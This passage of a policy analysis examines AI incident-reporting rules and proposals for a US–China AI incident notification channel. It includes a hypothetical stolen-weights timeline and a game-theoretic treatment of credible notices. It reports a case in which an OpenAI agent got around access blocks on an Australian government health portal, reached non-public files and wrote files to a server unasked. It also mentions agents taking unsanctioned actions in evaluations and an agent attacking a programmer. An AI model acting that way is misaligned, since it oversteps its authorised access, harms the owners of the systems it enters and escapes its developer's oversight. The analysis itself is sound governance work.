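Most of the 27 provisions are also incomplete. A usable reporting duty needs somebody to report to, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. Only three provisions have both a deadline and a penalty. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule on the use of generative AI in the courts. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions has a binding rule in force that requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

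Many governments instead extend an existing reporting system, such as one for data breaches or cyberattacks. This is quick and gives the job to an office that knows how to do it. Indian guidelines add AI-assisted exploitation to the events that organisations must report to the country's cyber response team within six hours. But an AI failure that causes no data breach or service outage may not have to be reported. Only South Korea's guidance for financial companies counts a concern that an incident may occur as grounds for a report, and that guidance is voluntary.

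The paper is a draft, and its coding involves judgement. The World Internet Conference found a similar gap using a different method on a sample of 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses.

Schwab and colleagues found 45 AI provisions in Australia across the four areas they studied, but only two concerned incident reporting, and the only guidance addressed to developers was not binding. Their data are from the end of July 2026. By then, an American AI model had accessed an Australian government system without permission, and the government did not know.

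### An agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", the company confirms in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). This happened during internal training and evaluation. The best-documented case involved the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The activity also involved sites and systems linked to a national health statistics institute, a state health department and a state crime statistics bureau, SBS News reports in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

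The agent had been researching public spending on medicines. When the site blocked it, it got around the blocks, reached files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's page *government of australia*. Nobody had asked it to. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called what it reached "not particularly sensitive".

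| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the restricted part of the portal |
| August | OpenAI discovers the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government department's general address |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the case public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

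The August date comes from Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An early Associated Press report on ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dated the access to 18 July. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which fits OpenAI's account.

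The Australian government therefore heard about the agent 84 days after the event. Its security agencies had not noticed, and an inquiry will examine why. The email went to a general inbox, a weakness that a named point of contact would fix. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until the briefing 12 days after the email arrived. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way.

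The inquiry will also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That is a reasonable question after an intrusion into government systems, but it gives the next company a reason to consult its lawyers before notifying anyone. South Africa's experience with Omicron gave health ministries a similar incentive.

This incident involved an American company, a friendly government and health statistics. If the agent had instead entered a Chinese ministry's system and written files there, the Chinese government would have had far more reason to suspect an American intelligence operation, and would have found an explanation 84 days later hard to believe.

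### What the rules would have required

Almost none of the definitions clearly covers the case. It was at least a hazard under the OECD's definition. To call it an incident, an official would have to decide that getting past the blocks or writing files to a server harmed somebody's rights or property, or that the portal was critical infrastructure. The government closed the portal afterwards and moved the data to more secure systems, but a statistics website is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure.

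The EU's definition of a serious incident is harder to meet, because the agent caused no death, serious damage or irreversible disruption. The code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, has the best chance of covering the incident, but someone would still have to argue that a breach of this size was serious.

In California and New York, the loss-of-control clause applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The deception clause requires no injury, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer, and this agent got past someone else's access controls. OpenAI would therefore probably have had no duty to report the case in California, and the same would be true in New York once its law takes effect.

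China's cybersecurity rules would have required the operator of a similar portal in China to report the incident. The operator in the Australian case did not know about the incident, so a one-hour deadline would have achieved no more than a fifteen-day one. Rules that rely on victims to report generally have this weakness, and AI agents that work unnoticed will make it worse.

OpenAI discovered the access at some point in August, so it took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. If New York's or California's law had covered the case, a report made that late would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline. It would also have missed California's 15-day deadline unless OpenAI made the discovery on or after 26 August. Meeting either deadline would not have helped the Australian government directly, because the report would have gone to a state office. California's law allows that office to pass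 reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

A rule requiring companies to report whenever an agent enters a foreign government's network without permission would clearly have covered the case. It would apply regardless of harm or motive, and OpenAI could have applied it using its own records. The difficulty is that such entries might happen often. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published 19 cases from ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people, as Schwab and colleagues note. Two AI developers published similar accounts that month. Governments would need to limit the rule to networks they care about, such as those of ministries, hospitals and power companies.

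### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues, whose work on alert criteria came up earlier, tested a more ambitious set of rules. They wanted to know which AI incidents should go to international level. Starting from 27 candidate considerations in AI law and in the rules for health, finance and other fields, they settled on eight:

1. *Cause.* Did AI contribute to the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
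2. *Scope.* Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control?
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors treat them as a group.
5. *Harm.* What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least Level 4 ("Severe")?
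6. *Spread.* Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. *Irreversibility.* Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An assessor works through these criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action is necessary. A yes to the third criterion leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed, much as a single case of smallpox does under Annex 2 of the health regulations.

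Gomez and colleagues left the intentions of whoever caused the incident out of the criteria because assessors can rarely determine them early on and do not need them to decide whether to escalate. Leaving out intent suits rivals better than excluding malicious acts, as the nuclear event scale does.

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
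| State-backed hackers use an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Thousands of people use a chatbot to make non-consensual sexualised images | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
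| A network of websites feeds disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Below the level for escalation |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
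| A military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| An AI company allegedly fails to warn police about a violent user | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

### One incident, gate by gate

The image case shows how the criteria work and what their limits are. At its peak, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. AI clearly contributed, but it is hard to establish for a single image whether the harm would have happened without it. No legal exclusion applied, and the case met none of the three conditions for immediate escalation.

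The fourth criterion changed the result because it let the assessors treat all the images, which came from the same feature, as one incident. A single image might rate Level 2 or 3 for severity, too low to escalate, but the group counted as severe. The harm also crossed borders, and the result was "escalate".

However, the paper is inconsistent about how severe the group of images was. It rates the case at Level 4 or 5 in one place, but elsewhere reports that neither this case nor the one on psychological harm reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine scores across categories. If the second account is right, neither case should have passed the severity test. A strict assessor might have issued only alerts for both, which would leave three escalations instead of five.

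The espionage case raises a similar doubt. Gomez and colleagues report that it triggered immediate escalation but do not explain which of the three conditions it met. It is not obvious that hackers who misuse a product have taken control of it from the developer. The fuller descriptions in a companion paper may settle this, but an official who has to decide quickly would need the answer in the criteria themselves.

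These doubts matter because the researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. They concede that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently. Their test also had no outside panel for comparison, unlike the test of Annex 2 by Haustein and colleagues. There is no agreed correct result for any of the ten incidents, so the five escalations are not evidence that the criteria are accurate. The exercise is more useful for finding where the criteria fail.

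The assessors discarded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring confirmation is sensible for a database but risky in a crisis. In the first turn of RAND's exercise, the players didn't yet know about the AI agents, so these criteria might have led them to discard the largest AI incident in history. An agreement between governments should therefore allow a notice when AI involvement is only suspected.

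The third criterion would be hard to apply to the Australian case. The agent did something its developer had not intended, and OpenAI didn't find out until August. Some officials would call that a loss of control. Others would reserve the term for a system that its developer can't stop, and nothing suggests that OpenAI couldn't have stopped this one. The most similar of the ten incidents is the agent that attacked the programmer, which led only to an alert. Because the eight criteria don't define "loss of control", two governments could apply them to the same case and reach different results.

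### Why incidents slip through

Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to what the triggers depend on, namely the data that anyone can detect and the definitions, including the harm categories and severity scale.

Developers see most of the early signs of an AI incident, but Gomez and colleagues argue that developers have the least reason to report them. Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

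The researchers identify four patterns in existing rules that cause officials to miss incidents. One is waiting for proof of harm when the danger begins earlier. For example, if officials wait until someone connects a stolen model to a death, they are too late to prevent that death.

Gomez and colleagues use California's law as their main example, but they misread it slightly. They write that the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage". The statute has two definitions, and the one that mentions property is for protecting employees who report dangers. The definition that governs a company's duty to report requires death or bodily injury, so a theft that led only to huge financial losses would not qualify under that clause. The duty is therefore narrower than they thought, which strengthens their criticism.

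Rules that treat each incident separately also miss harm that builds up across incidents, as in the image case. An EU regulation for the financial industry requires companies to add together computer failures that share a root cause. Schwab and colleagues looked for a similar requirement in the AI rules of the twenty jurisdictions they studied and found none. The two papers share two authors, so this is not fully independent support. Rival governments could likewise add together a series of small intrusions by one model, each too minor to report on its own.

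Some thresholds are impractical because they are hard to measure or set too high. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", as the EU's definition requires. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but Gomez and colleagues object that they leave out moderate harm, such as a breach that distresses 10,000 users. They are right about catastrophic harm, but they give too little weight to the clause on loss of control, under which one injury is enough.

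The EU's financial rules use several moderate thresholds instead of one very high one, including 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and losses above €100,000. Governments could agree on similar figures for AI incidents, such as hours without power or the number of hospitals affected. Both sides can count these, as they can the tanks and troops in the Stockholm document.

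The last pattern is continuous harm, with no single event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm always crosses borders, and it would trigger a reporting rule either constantly or never, depending on whether the rule counted it. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures on overlapping but different problems. A rival government is unlikely to mistake this kind of harm for an attack, so a first agreement on notification could reasonably leave it out.

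## Proposals for an AI notification agreement

Researchers had been designing agreements on AI incidents for more than five years before the United States and China agreed to set up a channel. The first proposals covered military drones and robot ships. Later ones cover companies' general-purpose models, and the most detailed, from 2026, name the offices that might run the channel.

### From robot ships to a hotline

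In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They worried that if a self-steering military craft lost its link to headquarters, or met a situation that its software handled badly, an opposing commander couldn't tell whether anyone intended what it did next. They modeled their proposal on the 1972 naval agreement and on prize law, the old wartime rules for ships whose captains were out of reach of orders.

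The agreement would set rules of the road for autonomous craft. Militaries could also tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas and use a hotline when something went wrong. The other side could check whether a drone was following the rules by watching its behavior from nearby, even though it couldn't inspect the drone's software. Horowitz and Scharre also explained how such rules fail. Governments tried to hold submarines to prize law in the early twentieth century, but the rules collapsed in the First World War because a submarine had to surface to comply, which exposed it to attack.

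Older agreements can fail to cover uncrewed craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, notes that this conduct would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The US–China rules of 2014 seem to have a similar gap in their definition of a military vessel, according to a draft paper that experts discussed at a CNAS workshop in 2023. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, the charity that funded the work, explains that the paper treated autonomous and remotely piloted craft alike because they differ only in their software, which a rival can't verify from a distance.

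A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, moved the discussion to general-purpose models. Participants wanted hotlines and a database of international security incidents involving such models, but Shoker and colleagues record that they could not settle what would count as an incident. It could be a model showing a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, or people misusing a model on a large scale. These would need very different notices. A developer discovers a new ability in testing, before any harm has occurred, and a government that disclosed the discovery would reveal to a rival what its companies' best models can do. By the time a government reports large-scale misuse, the victims may already have noticed it.

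Ruhl's 2024 proposal is closer to the channel that the two governments have now agreed on. It combines an AI hotline, over a new or existing link, with an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 nuclear accident agreement. In one of Ruhl's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that a model from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing should find the second case easier to discuss, since neither would be to blame.

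### The two designs of 2026

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published two designs that fit together. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, based on the maritime consultations that have outlasted several US–China quarrels. It would have four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
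3. Establish procedures for notification.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases, with appointed representatives leading the dialogue and a coordinating group overseeing several subgroups. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover both military and civilian matters. Including industry is a large departure from the maritime model. Two navies can reconstruct a near-collision from their own records, but governments depend on AI developers for much of the evidence about what a model did.

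Elmgren and Koh concentrate on the channel itself, for which they give seven guiding principles. It should be:

- bilateral
- narrow in scope and in routine use, so that it stays ready
- voluntary and limited to communication
- focused on risks that both countries share
- formally recognised, with provision for renewal
- run by civilian agencies
- open to later changes.

They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system fails or acts in a way nobody expected, or in which someone compromises or misuses it. The event must also put people or property in enough danger to call for "an urgent large-scale response". Gradual problems, such as a model slowly becoming less reliable, therefore fall outside the definition. Unlike most legal definitions, it requires only danger, not actual harm, so a large enough near miss can qualify.

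Three tiers would govern when and how officials use the channel. Elmgren and Koh draw on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Between two governments, these might be general exchanges in quiet times, a notice after an incident, and live technical contact while engineers are still trying to contain it. Officials would stick to technical facts and would not use the channel to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. For a standard form, the two governments could borrow from existing incident classification systems, including the OECD's.

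American officials may fear that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither government will use the channel as leverage if both expect to benefit from it. They saw signs of this shared interest in 2026. Anthropic's release of its Mythos model to only a limited group had seemed to change the Trump administration's view of the risks, and Xi had singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern.

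In a less encouraging survey, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked experts to rate twelve topics for official US–China talks on AI safety. The specialists in US–China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Incident notification was not one of them, although the two governments have agreed at least to set up a channel for it.

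### Voluntary or binding

Shoker and colleagues argue that governments join voluntary arrangements more readily because they don't have to stake their full credibility on them, and that they can revise them as the technology changes. Elmgren and Koh apply this general argument to the channel, which would impose no enforceable commitments.

The drawback of making notice optional is that a rival's silence would give a government little reassurance. If the government then found the rival's agent in its networks, it would have no grounds for complaining that nobody had told it.

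Horowitz and Scharre argue that their proposed agreement need not be legally binding, but that the parties would probably have to write it down so that each knows what to expect. A written list of four or five events that each government promises to announce would fit this description, and the Helsinki measures on military exercises worked in much the same way. Brookings, by contrast, wants the US–China dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices with nothing to negotiate. Such an exchange might make models safer in both countries, but it would not produce a shared list of events to announce, because the two governments would have to negotiate one.

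### Which offices should run it

Elmgren and Koh's main suggestion is for the State Department to run the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models before release. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. An "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, as the nuclear centre pairs a diplomat with a military officer.

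In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which also oversees safety assessments of AI models. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise. Elmgren and Koh therefore mention another option, in which the CAC would lead so that a warning reaches technical experts at once. This would give the CAC a larger role than it had in the earlier official talks, where it was one of several supporting agencies, according to Geopolitechs.

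Neither pairing would give the channel an owner with full authority over AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or groups of bodies with some part in governing frontier models, and finds that none clearly controls model testing, release decisions or diplomacy with China. At least eight Chinese bodies share the work on their side. A duty officer at the State Department could pass on a warning without settling who was in charge. But an officer who wanted a developer to disclose more, or wanted another agency's permission to share it, might spend the first night of an incident finding out who had the authority to act.

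The plan for civilian hosts rests on the expectation that military links are especially likely to break in a political quarrel, which the record since 1999 mostly supports. But the accidents that would most alarm a rival involve weapons, and during the Hainan crisis the Chinese foreign ministry could not make the military keep its promises.

Military staff may also be the only people able to find out what went wrong. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system misidentified the plane. Shoker and colleagues recount that the commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but trusted Aegis over his own judgment and said nothing. A diplomat who had to explain the shootdown to Tehran could have done little without the navy's records.

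Godek and Elmgren propose dividing the work, with existing defence channels handling military AI "in the physical world". Those channels suit incidents such as a stray drone, but a military program that escaped into civilian computer networks would be harder to assign. The two governments should therefore decide beforehand who sends the first message about such an incident.

### How much to cover

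Elmgren and Koh's threshold would keep the number of notices low. The incident in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health portal would not have met it, because no urgent large-scale response was needed. A narrow trigger avoids large numbers of false alarms, but it also leaves out small incidents that both sides could learn from, and leaves the channel idle for long periods. The tiers could address this by letting officials raise lesser incidents at routine meetings and keep urgent notices for those that can't wait.

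Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has suggested a compatible agenda for the dialogue, organised around the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Elmgren and Koh's list includes the first two. Many systemic risks build up slowly, like the problems Elmgren and Koh's definition excludes, so the two governments could discuss these risks without creating a duty to notify each other of them.

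Incidents that a government caused itself are more awkward. Elmgren and Koh would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other channels. If the United States used the AI link to accuse China of hacking, Chinese officials might stop answering it. But their list of shared risks includes "unintended cross-border effects", which could cover an accident with a government's own system.

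A state may not believe another state's notice about such an accident. An official involved in unofficial US–China talks on AI told DefenseScoop (2024) that the other side would typically assume the incident was intentional. The official said a military could not prove otherwise unless it had already done an immense amount of work on safety standards and transparency. The credibility of notices about a state's own accidents therefore depends on the routine exchanges about testing that would take up most of the dialogue's schedule.

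Few incidents will be "clearly" adversarial in the first hours. Officials could send a notice about any dangerous system that meets the threshold, then handle any dispute through another channel once they know who was responsible. Otherwise, a suspicion of hostile intent would be enough to close the notification channel when it is most useful.

### Two countries or many

Two governments can agree faster than twenty, and the United States and China lead in frontier AI. A second report from CNAS (2024), on uncrewed military systems, adds that an agreement between two such prominent countries might inspire others to join later. It also says that agreements among like-minded states have some value, because their shared norms can influence governments outside the group.

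But a bilateral channel leaves out most of the possible victims. Australia would have learned nothing from a US–China link in the summer of 2026. Criminals can rent computers in one country to attack another, and Ruhl's example of the model on the stock markets starts in a third country that might not be a party to the agreement. Shoker and colleagues add that in a world with three major military powers, one might try to exploit crisis communication between the other two.

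Several multilateral efforts are under way, mostly at the stage of definitions and preparation. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a conference that held half a day of closed discussions, partly to seek a shared understanding of unacceptable AI risks. At a United Nations meeting, Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability" as a starting point for the UN's 2027 dialogue on AI. Countries would first agree on terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident-reporting systems, and later work towards recognising each other's tests and audits.

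Britain has more political weight behind its plan. It takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
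- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Compact's second guardrail concerns incident reporting by companies. None of the four guardrails requires one government to notify another, so the Compact in its current form would not replace the US–China channel. It could still help the channel, because a government can only pass on what its companies have told it.

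Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the principles were meant to start a conversation, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The American government has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so that conversation may not get far. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This also leaves Britain's position a little weak, because it will be asking other countries for prompt reporting that it does not yet require of AI developers at home.

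### Notification as a first stage

Some advocates hope that notification will lead to stronger agreements. Shoker and colleagues argue that confidence-building measures can "start small" and grow into formal rules, which suits rivals with little trust. Elmgren and Koh want a channel that can later widen its scope, deepen coordination or add members. If governments later agreed to a treaty limiting AI development, notification would already have given them working definitions, named contacts and some experience of how the other side behaves.

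In a possible second stage of Ruhl's agreement, the parties would give notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Ruhl compares this to the advance notice of missile launches under the 1971 agreement. The comparison works for military systems, which a rival might see in action and misread, but it works less well for training runs. A radar operator can mistake a missile test for an attack, but a training run looks nothing like one, and announcing it mainly shows a rival how fast a company is moving. That information would be necessary for a treaty that capped the size of training runs, but not for a channel meant only to prevent misunderstandings.

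The prospect of a later treaty can also deter governments from making an initial agreement. The US government has said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and officials who take that view will look for signs of drift in any draft. Horowitz and Scharre saw a related danger that disagreement over a few details could derail a broad code of conduct. Negotiators who eventually want a treaty may do better to propose a notification agreement that would be worth having even if nothing followed it.

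### A theft, hour by hour

After the May summit in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Elmgren and Koh also give stolen weights as a reason for a channel. Suppose the governments are using Elmgren and Koh's design when, in March 2027, a criminal group steals the weights of an American company's frontier model, which can find and exploit software flaws with little supervision.

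| Hours after the theft | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The group finishes copying the weights |
| 9 | The developer's staff notice unusual outgoing traffic |
| 20 | They confirm the theft, and the company phones CAISI |
| 24 | The State Department sends a first notice to Beijing, which confirms receipt |
| 30 | Agents running on the stolen model attack hospitals in China and Brazil, using rented servers in a fourth country |
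| 31 | The Chinese hospitals report the attack to their authorities |
| 33 | Chinese officials send Washington a sample of the malicious traffic |
| 36 | The developer recognises its model, and Washington sends a second notice explaining how to block the attack |
| 40 | A patient is injured because a hospital's systems are down |
| 64 | Deadline in California and New York if there is an imminent risk to life |
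| 112 | New York's ordinary deadline |
| 140 | Deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code of practice |
| 400 | California's ordinary deadline |

The American deadlines assume that the developer hears of the injury at once, and the European one runs from the confirmed theft. The first notice might read:

> At about 09:00 GMT on 3 March, unknown persons copied the weights of an advanced AI model from a private company in the United States. The model can carry out cyberattacks with little supervision. No part of the US government is operating the copy. We do not know where it is, and attacks could begin at any time. Please confirm receipt. We will send more within 12 hours.

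The third sentence is the most useful to Chinese ministers six hours later, when what appears to be an American model attacks their hospitals. It also takes the State Department the longest to clear, because somebody has to ask the intelligence agencies. If the agencies are slow to answer, the department should send the rest without it.

Every message in the table that could limit the damage goes out before hour 40. Nobody has been hurt until then, and California and New York require companies to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the company's notice at hour 24 is voluntary. If the company had waited for a legal duty, China's hospitals would still have reported the attack within an hour under Chinese rules, and Beijing would have known, without any word from Washington, that an American model was attacking them.

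A shorter deadline of the usual kind would not fix this. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, which is fast by the standards of AI law. Even if that deadline applied to this theft and ran from the first suspicious traffic at hour 9, it would expire at hour 33, after the attack had begun. Governments would need a separate rule requiring developers to call as soon as they suspect that weights have been stolen, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and to supply the details later. They would also have to name the theft of a sufficiently capable model as a trigger, because at hour 24 two reasonable officials could disagree about whether the theft already requires "an urgent large-scale response".

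American officials might hesitate to send the notice even with such a rule. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, mention accusations of AI theft among the strains between the two countries, and at hour 20 Washington could not rule out that the thieves were Chinese state hackers. Beijing would also learn from the warning that a valuable American model had been stolen and that Chinese agencies might be able to get a copy. The second notice should therefore describe the attack traffic and leave out where the weights are stored. Washington could ask the country hosting the rented servers to seize them before telling anyone else the address.

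Brazil has heard nothing because it isn't a party to the channel. The officials who write to Beijing at hour 24 would have to warn other governments separately within six hours, perhaps starting with the contacts in the UN's cyber directory.

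## What notification can and cannot guarantee

The warning about the stolen model would restrain ministers in Beijing only if they believed it, but a government that had planned the attack could send the same warning. Economists and political scientists have modeled this kind of problem, and their work helps show how much a receiver can learn from a notice and when a government has reason to send an honest one.

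### What a receiver can learn

Suppose officials find a foreign AI agent in their networks and put the chance that it was sent as a deliberate attack at 10%. They believe the agent's home government sends a notice after 80% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 40% of attacks. The table applies these illustrative numbers to 1,000 such incidents.

| | Notice | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
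| Attacks | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Accidents | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Share that are attacks | 5% | 25% | 10% |

A notice lowers the officials' suspicion to about 5%, and silence raises it to 25%. The agreement has helped them tell some incidents from others, but it hasn't made them more trusting overall, because their average suspicion across all 1,000 incidents is still 10%.

Whether this prevents mistakes depends on how likely an attack must seem before ministers retaliate. If their threshold is 8%, then without notices they would retaliate every time, including after 900 accidents. With notices they would hold back in 760 cases, though 40 of those would be attacks. If their threshold is 20%, they would never retaliate without the agreement, but with it they would retaliate after the 240 incidents that brought no notice, 180 of which were accidents. An agreement can therefore do harm by making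 the lack of a notice look suspicious. A sensible safeguard is to require a government to ask about an incident before it concludes anything from silence.

The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Suspicion after a notice | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 25% |
| Attackers send notices 80% of the time | 10% | 10% |
| Attackers send notices 8% of the time | 1% | 34% |
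| Suspicion starts at 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Each of the five steps works 80% of the time | 8% | 11% |

In the second row, attackers send notices as often as governments that have had accidents, so a notice doesn't help distinguish an attack from an accident. The fourth row more closely resembles a crisis over Taiwan, where even a fairly reliable notice would leave a one in three chance of an attack.

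The last row returns to the five steps, from detection to correct reading, that must all succeed for a notice to get through. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a notice gets through after about 33% of accidents (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An attacker sending a false notice can skip the first three steps, because the attacker already knows about the operation. If 40% of attackers send one and only the last two steps can fail, a notice gets through after about 26% of attacks (0.4 × 0.8² ≈ 0.26), not far below the rate for accidents. Delays in companies and confusion in ministries can therefore remove most of a notice's value as evidence that an incident was an accident, even if governments lie no more than before.

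### Why anyone would believe a notice

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. It finds that the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course notes (2024) adds that the sender can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. If the sender wants the same reaction whatever the truth is, and the receiver has only two options, the messages are worthless.

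A government wants others to believe its incident was an accident whether or not it was, so an unsupported claim that it was an accident should not change anyone's mind.

Reports of severity are more promising, because both governments want somebody to stop a runaway agent. An example adapted from Wolitzky shows the limits of such reports. Incidents have a severity from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and the victim's government wants a response of matching strength. The government where the incident began wants a response 0.75 weaker. If the victim believed every report, a government with a level 4 incident would report level 3, since a response of 3 is closer than 4 to the 3.25 it wants, so precise reports are not credible.

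Reports are believable if they use only two broad categories, "level 4" and "below level 4". The victim responds to a "below level 4" report with a 2, the average of the lower levels. A government with a level 4 incident would therefore get a response of 2 by lying and 4 by telling the truth, and 4 is closer to the 3.25 it prefers. Finer distinctions would not be believable, which favours a notice form with very few severity levels. Believability also depends on some overlap of interests. When Lim and Kok reported in September on the plan for an alert system, experts saw this overlap in areas such as cybersecurity.

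A notice can be more than cheap talk if the sender has something to lose by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from senders who can withhold facts but can't lie about them to senders who can lie freely. A notice about an AI agent would fall in between, because the receiver can test a sample of the agent's traffic against its own records but can't test the claim that no official gave the order.

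*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their messages credible. They can tie their hands, by making a commitment that would hurt them at home if they broke it, or they can sink costs, by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. The paper is about how leaders show what they are prepared to do, but the idea also applies to incident notices. Sending a notice that explains how to block an agent sinks a cost, because an attacker who sent it would be ending the attack. The signal is weaker if the agent has already copied everything it was sent to get.

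Such instructions are useful even to a receiver who thinks the sender is lying about the cause. Engineers can test them and, if they work, use them to protect the hospitals while ministers still dispute the cause.

The numbers in the first table are also the receiver's own beliefs, and officials on the receiving side may disagree about them. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both of Fearon's methods affected how determined the members thought a state was. But how credible members found the signals varied with their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. The second row of the table above applies to a minister who assumes that a rival always sends a cover story, and no wording of the notification will change that minister's mind.

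### When a government gains by telling

A government gains by giving notice when the harm it can expect from being misread exceeds the cost of disclosure. More exactly, it should compare the cost with how much a notice would reduce that harm. It should notify if

(d × s − n) × H > C

where

- *d* is the chance that the other government would trace the incident to this country without help
- *s* is the chance that it would then treat the incident as an attack
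- *n* is the chance that it would do so after a notice
- *H* is the harm of being treated as an attacker
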